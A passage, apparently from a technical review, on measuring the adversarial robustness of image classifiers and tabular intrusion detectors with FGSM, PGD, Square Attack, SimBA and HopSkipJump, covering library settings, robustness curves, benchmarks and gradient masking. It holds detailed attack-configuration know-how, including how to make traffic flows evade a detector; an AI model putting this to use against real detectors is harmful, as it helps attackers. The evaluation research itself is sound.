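The example also shows how much Square Attack depends on the number of queries. Its first query tests a random combination of signs, which has a one-in-eight chance of success just above ε = 0.2. The chance rises to two in eight above 0.28, three in eight above 0.47 and four in eight above 1.4. Stopping after this first query would make the classifier look far more robust than it is.

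### Preparing the model

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox supports tables as well as images, and it can wrap scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models. Whether a given attack can run on a wrapped model depends on what the model returns and on the layout of the data:

| Attack | Needed from the model | Layout of the input | Mask documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD | Gradients of the loss | Plain vectors work | Yes |
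| Square Attack | Scores | No shape given; image layout is the safe choice | No |
| SimBA | Probabilities, not logits | Described in terms of images | No |
| HopSkipJump | Predicted labels | Plain vectors work | Yes |

SimBA needs probabilities rather than logits (raw scores) because it checks the output for only one class. With two classes, a step can lower the correct class's logit by 1 and the other's by 2. This makes the correct class more probable, but SimBA would still accept the step if it used logits.

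HEART (2024), a library that extends ART's HopSkipJump class, raises an error if the labels of a two-class model come as a single column. A detector that returns only the probability p of an attack should therefore return the pair (1 − p, p) instead.

HEART also takes the class with the highest output as the predicted label, which for two classes means a threshold of 0.5, but many detectors use a different threshold. If a detector flags every flow with p of at least 0.1, it flags a flow at p = 0.3, but HopSkipJump would treat that flow as harmless and search for a change that makes it look malicious. The evaluator can fix this by rescaling p so that 0.1 becomes 0.5, for example with 5p below the threshold and 0.5 + (p − 0.1)/1.8 above it. The rescaling preserves the order of the scores, so Square Attack and SimBA still accept the same steps, but they now stop when the score crosses the detector's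 own threshold.

**Layout.** Square Attack needs a height and a width to place its squares. Torchattacks accepts only arrays of images, channels, height and width, with values between 0 and 1. For ART's version, it is safest to put each vector into such an array and have a wrapper flatten it again before the model sees it. The predictions don't change, but the choice of layout changes the attack. With 42 features:

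- A 6 × 7 grid with one channel leaves room for squares, but makes unrelated features neighbours. A 2 × 2 square in the top left corner covers features 1, 2, 8 and 9. ART's default first fraction, p_init = 0.8, gives a side of about six, the full height of the grid, so a smaller fraction is better.
- A single row of 42 has no room for a square with a side longer than one. Depending on the code, the attack may trim the squares, fail with an error or never update at all.
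- One pixel with 42 channels turns the search into guessing. Every square covers the whole input, so each update draws new signs for all 42 features, and the attack can't improve on part of an earlier combination.

SimBA's documentation mentions image size, channels and a two-dimensional frequency space, so the same wrapper is advisable for SimBA. With attack = "px" and a random order, the layout doesn't affect the search, because SimBA changes one value at a time.

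ART documents a mask for FGSM, PGD and HopSkipJump that is zero for features that must stay fixed. HEART's code also applies this mask to HopSkipJump's starting points. For Square Attack and SimBA, the evaluator can use a wrapper that restores the protected features to their original values before every query. SimBA then rejects any step on a protected feature, using two queries each time.

Restoring the protected features only after the attack has finished doesn't work as well. In the linear example, suppose feature 1 may not change and ε is 0.5. Without this constraint, Square Attack may test the perturbation (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which brings the margin to −0.05, and stop there. Restoring feature 1 raises the margin to 0.95, so the attack appears to have failed, even though (0, 0.5, −0.5) is allowed and succeeds.

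**Value ranges.** ART's PGD clips every altered input to the permitted data range, which the user sets on the model wrapper. If the user sets no range, HEART's HopSkipJump uses the smallest and largest values among the inputs it is attacking. An input's limits can then change with the batch, and every feature gets the same limits, even if it is binary. Passing a minimum and maximum for each feature avoids both problems, since the numerical functions HEART uses for random starts and clipping accept arrays.

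FGSM and PGD also accept an array of budgets, one per feature, while the other attacks take at most a single number. To give features different budgets in all five attacks, an evaluator can first divide each feature by its budget and then use one ε for all features.

### A procedure for the five curves

ART runs attacks but leaves the comparison to its users. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, make this criticism of attack toolkits in general. The following steps make the five curves comparable:

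1. Choose one set of test inputs and use it for every attack. Record a distance of 0 for each input that the model already gets wrong, and attack only the rest. ART's FGSM, PGD and Square Attack use the model's predictions as labels unless the user supplies the true ones, so without this step they could push a misclassified input into its correct class.
2. Fix the feature scaling, the value ranges and the list of changeable features, and apply them to all five attacks.
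3. Use L∞ throughout, with norm = inf for HopSkipJump and attack = "px" for SimBA.
4. Choose a grid of budgets and run FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and SimBA at each of them. For SimBA, set epsilon to the budget and cap the total change to each feature.
5. Scale PGD's step with the budget, for example α = 2ε/K.
6. Give the black-box attacks the same number of queries per input and print that number next to the curves.
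7. Run HopSkipJump once per input, finish with a binary search, and count a success at every ε at or above the distance it found.
8. Submit every returned input to the real model again. Check its label and measure how far it is from the original.
9. For each input, keep the smallest successful change found by any attack. Draw the curve of these minimums along with the five separate curves.

Published settings for step 5 vary. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) plots curves from ε = 0.01 to 0.20 and uses 40 steps of ε/4, enough to cross the allowed range several times. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) uses the Foolbox library's defaults of 40 steps of ε/30. These steps total 1.33ε, which is less than the 2ε between a feature's two limits.

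The query limit in step 6 should apply to each point on the curve. With a limit of 5,000 queries and ten ε budgets, Square Attack uses up to 50,000 queries per input, while HopSkipJump covers all ten budgets with 5,000. That is fair if the curve is meant to show what an attacker with a known ε can do in 5,000 queries. If the evaluator's computing time is the constraint, HopSkipJump takes less of it to produce a whole curve. HEART counts HopSkipJump's queries, but it records L2 distances even when the attack runs in L∞, so those distances can't be plotted on the L∞ axis.

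Step 8 matters most when the evaluator repairs the altered inputs. Silva and colleagues round whole-number features and, where several columns encode one category, keep only the highest value. Such repairs can enlarge a change or undo a successful attack, so measurements taken beforehand may no longer hold.

After an attack succeeds, a binary search along the line back to the original input can also reduce the distance, and about ten queries are enough. In the linear example, SimBA with a step of 0.3 may succeed after changing two features, at (−0.3, 0.3, 0). The search finds that 78% of this change is enough, which reduces the distance from 0.3 to 0.233. The smaller change still satisfies the mask.

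The minimum in step 9 is often only slightly better than the strongest single attack. For one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies of 61.74%, 59.54%, 60.12% and 66.63% under four attacks, and 59.53% when they counted an input as broken if any of the four succeeded. The weaker attacks are mainly useful when the strongest one fails on a particular model.

Silva and colleagues instead combine several attacks into one robustness score with their tool, AURORA. It gives a successful change full weight up to a threshold distance calculated from the dataset, and the weight then falls to a tenth at twice that distance. AURORA reports a standard score that aggregates all the attacks and a worst-case score based on the most effective attack for each goal. If the aggregate is an average, adding a weak attack makes the model look more robust. A single score also can't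 show at which budgets the model fails.

Evaluators choose different attacks, and these five are not a standard set. The closest match is the study by Rajhans and Khawarey, which used the other four but replaced SimBA with ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from tiny changes to each feature. AURORA also has five attacks, but only one of them, Carlini & Wagner, needs gradients. The five compared here do follow common advice, repeated in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), to include at least one attack without gradients and one that uses only labels.

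### What the gaps between the curves mean

If all five attacks obey the same norm and restrictions, the higher of two curves is the less accurate one. A gap is therefore first of all evidence about the attacks, and the useful question is why one of them missed changes that the other found. These are the likeliest reasons when the attacks have direct access to the model:

| Pair | If the first curve is higher | If the second curve is higher |
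|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD | The loss bends within the budget | PGD's steps are badly sized, or it got stuck |
| FGSM, Square Attack | One gradient gives the wrong signs for the full step | Too few queries, or a poor layout |
| FGSM, SimBA | A feature's effect over a full step differs from its slope at the input | Too few queries, or early steps that later proved wrong |
| FGSM, HopSkipJump | The harmful changes lie off FGSM's single line | Too few queries, or a poor starting point |
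| PGD, Square Attack | Gradient masking, a poor loss or bad PGD settings | Random search needs more queries |
| PGD, SimBA | The same faults in PGD | Some features must change together |
| PGD, HopSkipJump | The same faults, or PGD stepped over a harmful region | Noisy direction estimates, or a poor starting point |
| Square Attack, SimBA | Blocks or stripes that don't suit the features | SimBA can't change several features in one step |
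| Square Attack, HopSkipJump | Flat scores, or harmful values between −ε and +ε | Labels give too little information for the query budget |
| SimBA, HopSkipJump | The same, or features that must change together | Too few queries, or a poor starting point |

Square Attack or SimBA can beat PGD because the model masks its gradients or because PGD's step size is bad, so the gap alone doesn't establish masking. For a transformer designed for tabular data, Zaro measured a detection rate of 82.4% under white-box PGD at ε = 0.5 and 66.7% under SimBA. PGD clearly missed many harmful changes, but finding out why would take further PGD runs with other step sizes, losses and starting points. For Zaro's convolutional network, the rates were 22.0% and 18.7%. SimBA's result there ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% across five training runs, so a gap this small might not recur with another set of runs.

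Differentiable models normally have lower robust accuracy under gradient attacks than under black-box attacks, but this gap doesn't show that hiding the gradients protects them. Croce and Hein found 31.0% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss on a defended ImageNet classifier, compared with 46.8% under Square Attack. The adversarial perturbations behind this 15.8-point difference exist whether or not the attacker can see gradients. A longer random search, or a transfer attack from a good substitute model, might find some of them.

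The gap between HopSkipJump and the score-based attacks does not measure how much security a company gains by returning labels instead of probabilities. To be evidence of that gain, the gap would have to persist after the attacks had stopped improving with more queries, and even then it would apply only to these algorithms.

On a tree ensemble, the PGD curve may lie above Square Attack's simply because the substitute model was poor. Changing the substitute moves the FGSM and PGD curves even though the ensemble stays the same.

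On a differentiable model, it is reassuring if all five curves coincide, because the attacks use different information. However, all except HopSkipJump mostly test the ends of each feature's range, so they can miss failures confined to a narrow band inside the budget. HopSkipJump is the most likely to find such failures, but it may also miss them if it has few queries or a poor starting point.

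## Experiments on image classifiers

Most measurements of these attacks come from neural networks that classify photographs or handwritten digits. The original papers mainly counted how many queries an attack needs. Later work ran many attacks on the same defended networks and compared how far each one lowered accuracy, a comparison more useful for robustness curves.

### Query counts in the original papers

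In 2019, Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images that it classified correctly. The median number of queries was 944 with single-pixel steps and 582 with low-frequency waves. The averages were much higher, at 1,665 and 1,283, because a few images took far more queries than the rest. SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of the images with single-pixel steps and 97.8% with low-frequency waves. Bandits-TD, the strongest earlier score-based attack in the comparison, averaged 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5%.

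The low-frequency version was faster on ImageNet but less reliable. In targeted attacks, it still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. The low-frequency version was not faster on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, where its targeted attacks took a median of 312 queries, compared with 297 for the pixel version.

In these tests, SimBA kept adding steps until the label changed, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The average L2 length of the perturbation was 3.98 with pixels and 3.06 with waves. The query counts therefore measure the attack's speed, not the network's robust accuracy at any particular ε.

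Andriushchenko and colleagues did set a limit when they compared Square Attack with other score-based attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The closest competitor by average queries was SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient:

| Network | Square Attack, average queries | SignHunter, average queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
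| Inception v3 | 197 | 471 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 129 | 1.8 |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 95 | 3.1 |

The paper's abstract mentions this gain of 1.8 to 3 times. Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so its initial random stripes often fooled that network by themselves.

The same researchers ran Square Attack and low-frequency SimBA on these networks with an L2 budget of 5. The medians below cover only the images on which both attacks, and also Bandits, succeeded:

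| Network | SimBA, failures | Square Attack, failures | SimBA, median queries | Square Attack, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 35.5% | 7.1% | 552 | 181 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.7% | 0.7% | 446 | 116 |
| VGG-16 | 7.9% | 0.8% | 332 | 80 |

Restricting the comparison to shared successes matters a lot. If each attack's average covers all its own successes, Square Attack needs 1,100 queries on Inception v3 and SimBA only 651. Square Attack's average is higher because it includes many difficult images on which SimBA failed. Robust accuracy at a fixed query budget avoids this problem because it also counts failures.

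For HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 100 from ImageNet. They compared it with Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method that proposes random moves towards the original image and keeps those that stay misclassified. These are the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet:

| Queries | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack | Ratio |
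|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 2.78 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.21 | 2.34 | 11 |
| 20,000 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 2 |

HopSkipJump was ahead throughout, but the size of its lead depends on when the evaluator stops.

All three papers attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in L2, so their results can be roughly compared at ε = 5. Square Attack succeeded on 99.3% of images with a median of 170 queries, and low-frequency SimBA on 87.3% with a median of 467. HopSkipJump's median distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 2.30 after 5,000, so it needed between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to break half of its images at ε = 5, about 6 to 30 times Square Attack's median. The papers used different images, and HopSkipJump was tested on only 100, but seeing only labels clearly increased the number of queries needed by a large factor.

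### The usual order on adversarially trained networks

Ordinary image networks break so easily that most attacks reach nearly 100% success on them. Adversarially trained networks separate the attacks better. Croce and Hein ran the four parts of AutoAttack on 25 defended CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ budget of 8/255, using the whole test set of 10,000 images. One of them was the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 87.14%:

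| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 44.28% |
| FAB, a gradient-based minimum-norm attack | 44.75% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 53.10% |
| All four, keeping any success | 44.04% |

The three gradient attacks are within half a point of one another, and Square Attack is more than eight points behind. This order is typical. Square Attack left accuracy higher than cross-entropy Auto-PGD did on 20 of the 25 networks, and higher than targeted Auto-PGD did on all 25. On the ten most robust networks, it trailed cross-entropy Auto-PGD by 4 to 9 points. On four other CIFAR-10 networks, in L2 at ε = 0.5, it trailed by 8 to 11 points.

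On these ten networks, Square Attack added very little to the ensemble. Combining all four attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.24 points more than targeted Auto-PGD alone, or 24 images out of 10,000, and FAB may have broken some of those. In the L2 tests on CIFAR-10, the other three attacks broke no images that targeted Auto-PGD had missed.

Square Attack is more valuable where a gradient attack fails. It beat cross-entropy Auto-PGD on the remaining five networks, one of which kept 35.82% accuracy under Square Attack and 89.48% under cross-entropy Auto-PGD. Targeted Auto-PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero, so the 89.48% was due to a weakness in the cross-entropy attack. Ordinary PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss too. An evaluator who runs FGSM, PGD and Square Attack without a targeted attack or another loss therefore depends on Square Attack more than one who runs AutoAttack.

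The order of the attacks also changes with the dataset. On nine defended MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight and tied for first on the other. One of these networks, which Mądry and colleagues trained by the same method as their CIFAR-10 network, kept 90.57% accuracy under either version of Auto-PGD and 88.56% under Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues lowered the Square Attack figure to 88.25% with 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. This score-based attack nearly matched the best white-box result at the time, 88.13%.

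### Several budgets on one network

A single budget can't show whether two curves keep the same distance. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked Mądry's MNIST network in L2, although its training had covered only L∞ changes. The black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
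| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The researchers attribute PGD's poor results to gradient masking. Restarts helped, but even with 100 of them, the PGD curve was 43 points above Square Attack's at ε = 2.0. Like Square Attack, SimBA doesn't use gradients, but it was weaker than a single run of PGD at every budget, so avoiding gradients is evidently not enough if the search is poor.

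At ε = 3.0, single-start PGD and SimBA agree to within half a point, but both are about 57 points too high. Their agreement is a coincidence at this budget, and the curves are 8 points apart at ε = 2.0. An evaluator who had run only these two attacks might have taken the agreement between a white-box and a black-box method as confirmation that the results were correct.

### The same attack in different libraries

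Two evaluators can also get different curves from attacks with the same name. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors. It used five CIFAR-10 networks with the full test set and four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and nearly all ran with their default settings.

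Attacks that use a fixed perturbation budget ε, such as FGSM and PGD, had to split the available passes among several values of ε. The benchmark doubled or halved ε until the attack switched between success and failure, then used binary search to find the smallest ε that succeeded. With ten runs per image, PGD had about 100 steps per run.

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compared its robustness curve with the best known curve, the per-image minimum over all the tested attacks. Let A be the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the best curve, and ε₀ the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Then

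optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − A) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − A*)

An attack that matches the best curve has an optimality of 100%, and one that finds nothing up to ε₀ has an optimality of 0%. The score is fairly lenient. If an attack overestimated every distance by 20% on the ten inputs used earlier to illustrate a robustness curve, its optimality would still be 94%, because the most robust input sets ε₀ and the errors on the other inputs are small relative to it.

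Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks in L∞, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% and FGSM 62.9%. The averages hide large differences between networks and libraries, as three of the networks show:

| Defence | FGSM, five libraries | PGD, ART | PGD, Foolbox | Auto-PGD, ART | Auto-PGD, original code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | 84.1% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 62.0% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial training | 62.1% | 85.3% | 96.5% | 92.6% | 99.0% |
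| Obfuscated gradients | 51.8% | 86.6% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 93.2% |

FGSM is so simple that all five libraries gave the same score on each network. ART's PGD was better than Foolbox's on two networks and 11 points worse on the third.

ART's Auto-PGD was consistently weaker than the original. Its average score was 77.5% in L∞ and about 26% in L1, compared with 90.9% for the original code. Cinà and colleagues trace the L1 gap to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points, while the original starts from one. The extra starts used up the passes before the search could reach smaller budgets. A single start therefore suits an evaluator with a tight limit on passes, while someone with plenty of computing time may benefit from all five. Cinà and colleagues also give the 26% figure in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, without mentioning that it applies only to L1.

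Under the L2 norm, ART's basic iterative method averaged 22.6%, while its PGD averaged 82%. The two methods differ only in PGD's random start, so a gap this large probably comes from ART's code or default settings. The PGD class is the better choice for ART users who want an L2 curve.

An attack's original code isn't always the best implementation. On ImageNet in L∞, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the DLR loss.

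AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, so it has no optimality scores for Square Attack, SimBA or HopSkipJump. But the way it handles unequal computing budgets would suit them well. It wraps the model in a counter, stops the attack at the limit, and keeps the best adversarial example found so far, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one.

### Ensembles that approach the best known curve

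No single attack in AttackBench matched the best known curve on every network. Targeted Auto-PGD had the highest average optimality in L∞, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide a limited number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack most increases average optimality per added query. They built ensembles this way on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

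In L∞, the ensemble reached an average optimality of 99.29% on the 13 test networks with 4,000 queries per image. Tripling the queries to 12,000 raised this by 0.28 points, to 99.57%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with AttackBench's because the best known curve here comes from a different pool of attacks and networks.

With 12,000 queries, the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13 networks in L∞ and on 12 in L2. The results were closer at the single budget that AutoAttack normally uses, where, on average, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower in L∞ and the new ensemble left it 1.5 points lower in L2.

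This comparison also provides recent evidence about black-box attacks on adversarially trained networks. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, while Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only gradient-based methods. If Square Attack regularly found failures that gradient methods miss, AutoAttack should have had a clear lead. Its largest lead on any of the 13 networks in L∞ was 0.9 points. The ensembles differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate Square Attack's contribution, but the small lead is consistent with the small gains in the 2020 results. Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles are unreliable for defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts, which is where black-box attacks are most needed.

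They also ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed. The choice of norm mattered even more for some networks. The network that ranked first over the whole L∞ curve ranked 16th over the L2 curve.

### From pixels to feature vectors

The query counts don't apply to feature vectors, which are usually much shorter than images. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump converged in fewer queries on MNIST than on the larger images, and suggested that the number of queries depends on the input's dimension and the smoothness of the decision boundary. SimBA's median of 944 queries is therefore almost useless for estimating how long an attack on a traffic detector would take. The distances don't apply either, because they depend on how the features are scaled.

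The ranking of the attacks is also uncertain. It reverses between CIFAR-10 and MNIST, although both consist of small images and the defended models are all neural networks. Square Attack's lead over SimBA may shrink on tabular data, where square-shaped changes lose their advantage. The gap between Square Attack and PGD may also be much smaller, because 5,000 queries cover far more of the useful changes to a short vector than to a photograph. The image results are even less informative about PGD on tree ensembles, where it would have to use a substitute model.

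Findings about the search procedure are a better guide, because too many restarts under a fixed limit, an unsuitable loss or a library's default settings can weaken an attack on any differentiable model.

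## Re-evaluations that show when a curve is wrong

High accuracy under attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Researchers learned to tell the two apart mainly by attacking published defences again. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on broken gradients. Attacks designed to get around this, within the budgets chosen in the defences' own papers, reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and the other kept 15% at ε = 0.015.

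### Tests that a sound evaluation should pass

A year later, Carlini and colleagues turned the lessons of such audits into a checklist. Its basic tests compare two results whose order the evaluator can predict:

- Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks. PGD can correct its direction and FGSM can't, so if PGD does less damage, it has probably got stuck or its steps have the wrong size, as in Rajhans and Khawarey's tabular experiments.
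- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because an attacker with gradients can also read scores and labels. This should hold for individual inputs as well as on average. If only a gradient-free attack breaks certain inputs, the evaluator should look for what they have in common.
- More steps should not help the model. An attack that keeps its best result can't get worse by searching longer, so accuracy should fall and then level off. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, white-box attacks usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though a few models have needed a million.
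- Accuracy should reach zero at a large enough budget, because an unlimited attacker can replace the input with a real example of another class. The curve's horizontal axis should extend far enough to show this.
- Random noise should do less damage than an attack, because an attack searches for a harmful direction. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred inputs. The search starts far from the input and, after each success, accepts only smaller changes.

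Some curves can be shown to be wrong without rerunning an attack. For at least half of the MNIST digits, the most similar image with a different label is less than 9 away in L2 distance. An accurate classifier therefore can't have a median adversarial distance above 9, even if its curve shows a higher value.

A small violation is weaker evidence, because PGD can do poorly at one budget by chance. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of models with quantum attention, ran PGD separately at each budget. The loss should never fall as the budget grows, but it fell in 5 of 40 cases. Every model still passed the audit's other checks for masking.

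For its final curves, the audit carries successful changes forward from smaller budgets to larger ones. This hides one of the most useful warning signs, accuracy that rises with ε. An evaluator should check the separate runs before carrying successes forward.

### How a model masks its gradients

A model that fails these tests often has masked gradients, which means that following its gradients doesn't lead to harmful changes even though such changes exist nearby. Gradients can be masked in several ways, and each affects the five attacks differently.

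**Non-differentiable steps.** Suppose a defence rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero, as in a tree ensemble, and FGSM does nothing. A change of 0.2 passes through the rounding intact, so Square Attack and SimBA work as well as before at that budget. Quantised networks, which round their internal values to save memory and computation, have the same problem. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that black-box attacks and transfer attacks from a full-precision copy still work against them.

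A white-box attacker can also repair the gradient with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a method from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the model normally to get its output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. This assumption is nearly true, and the small errors matter little over many PGD steps. The rounding should stay in place when computing the output, because removing it there too made the attack many times weaker or useless against some defences.

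**Randomness.** Some defences add fresh noise to the input or the network at every query, so each gradient is partly random. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) reduces this randomness by averaging many gradients at each step. For example, suppose a feature's true gradient is 1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient then has the right sign 58% of the time, compared with 84% for an average of 25 gradients and 98% for an average of 100.

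Randomness also harms the black-box attacks. SimBA and Square Attack may accept a bad step because of a lucky score, and a single misleading label can spoil HopSkipJump's binary search. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues considered randomised models the most common kind that defeats gradient-free attacks. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposed randomising the outputs to defeat such attacks. Randomness can also make an attack look more successful than it is. A random model sometimes gives a wrong label by chance, so an attack that stops at the first wrong label can record a success that doesn't recur. The evaluator can detect this by submitting each altered input several times.

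**Saturated outputs.** When a model is extremely confident, its cross-entropy loss can become flat, a problem that Croce and Hein's DLR loss avoids. SimBA can fail for a similar reason. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logits differ by about 17, and small improvements in the attack then no longer change it. PGD and Square Attack can avoid this by using the difference between logits as their loss. Defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output can also make gradients vanish or grow too large to be useful.

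| Cause | FGSM and PGD | Square Attack and SimBA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the input | Fail without BPDA | Work if their steps are larger than the rounding | Works, with rougher direction estimates |
| Fresh randomness at every query | Weakened; averaging gradients helps | Weakened | Often unstable |
| Saturated probabilities | May fail with cross-entropy loss | SimBA may stall; Square Attack works on logits | Works |
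| Scores cut to 0 or 1 | Fail unless the attacker uses the logits behind them | Stall | Works |
| Training that makes gradients misleading | FGSM fails; PGD may need many restarts | Usually work | Usually works |

HopSkipJump is slow, but it is the hardest of the five to block by accident, because any deterministic classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary. Some other black-box attacks are much easier to block, including simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Carlini and colleagues recommend as a check. SPSA estimates the gradient from small random changes to all the features. If those changes are smaller than the rounding, SPSA usually detects no change in the classifier's output either.

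### Black-box searches that beat PGD

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on several defences that mask their gradients. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are training methods that constrain a network's logits. Post-averaging averages the network's predictions over random points around the input. These are the robust accuracies in L∞:

| Defence and dataset | ε | PGD | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack |
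|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Post-averaging, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 88.4% | Not reported | 15.8% |
| Post-averaging, ImageNet | 8/255 | 76.1% | Not reported | 0.4% |

For the logit methods, PGD needed 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10 to reach accuracies similar to those from a single Square Attack run of at most 20,000 queries. The gradients were of some use, but PGD failed from most starting points. Running PGD once on the MNIST networks would have overestimated their robust accuracy by about 60 percentage points.

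Post-averaging did not hinder Square Attack, even though the defense is random. A likely reason is that averaging over many points keeps the scores fairly steady from one query to the next.

A black-box attack can also outperform white-box attacks by a small margin. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58% at ε = 0.3, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack at the time. Square Attack had 50 restarts, and a difference of 0.75 points is weak evidence that the network masks its gradients.

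The comparison is only useful if the black-box attack is strong. In the L2 tests on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, SimBA reduced accuracy less than a single run of PGD, and SignHunter reduced it even less, leaving 95.9% accuracy at a budget of 2.0. With either one as the check, PGD would have looked stronger, as expected, and an evaluator would have missed the masking that Square Attack exposed. SignHunter failed because it only tried changing every pixel by an equal amount, up or down, whereas harmful L2 changes tend to concentrate on a few pixels.

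This weakens some recent evidence from *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which compares PGD with SPSA on a range of models and finds SPSA weaker on all but one, a Laplace RFC. The paper concludes that only this model masks its gradients. But SPSA used just 16 random samples for each gradient estimate, or 32 for some models, so it might have been weaker than PGD even where PGD performed badly. The finding that the Laplace RFC masks its gradients is more convincing than the finding that the other models don't, because a weak black-box attack is unlikely to outperform a white-box attack that works properly.

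### Sabre and the one-line correction

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted the defence Sabre in 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* showed that the published evaluation had serious flaws that clearly indicated gradient masking, and traced the masking to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line of that code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%, so the robustness originally reported had reflected only the failure of the attack.

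In response, Sabre was revised to include a component that its paper had not described. The new version had a second bug, and changing one more line broke it as well.

Public code made these corrections possible. When Athalye and colleagues audited the ICLR defences, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing their security.

### Automated screening

Software can check for masked gradients routinely. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents an open-source framework, distinct from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, that looks for masking before it starts the expensive attacks. It calculates three signals and flags a model if at least two exceed their thresholds:

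- The average length of the loss gradient is above 0.1.
- The gap between white-box and black-box results is above 0.15.
- The gradient's sensitivity to small random noise is above 0.1.

If the gap refers to robust accuracy, 0.15 means 15 percentage points. The 20-point gap between PGD and Square Attack for logit squeezing on CIFAR-10 would exceed this threshold, and SimBA's lead over PGD on one of Zaro's intrusion detectors would barely exceed it. Square Attack's two-point lead over Auto-PGD on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network would fall below it. A threshold this high catches severe masking and filters out small differences that could come from chance or settings. But it can also miss a problem that affects only a tenth of the inputs, which an input-by-input comparison would reveal.

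Talluri tested the screening on 12 configurations known to mask their gradients, and it detected 11 (92%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. Detection fell to 83% without the gap signal, about one configuration fewer, and to 67% without the gradient-length signal.

Even the 92% is probably optimistic, because Talluri chose the gradient-length threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 configurations. The thresholds also come from a single leaderboard of CIFAR-10 models, and Talluri leaves tests on other datasets to future work. The gradient-length signal flagged two of ten leaderboard models, but the rate of false alarms is unknown because no separate test established whether those two mask their gradients.

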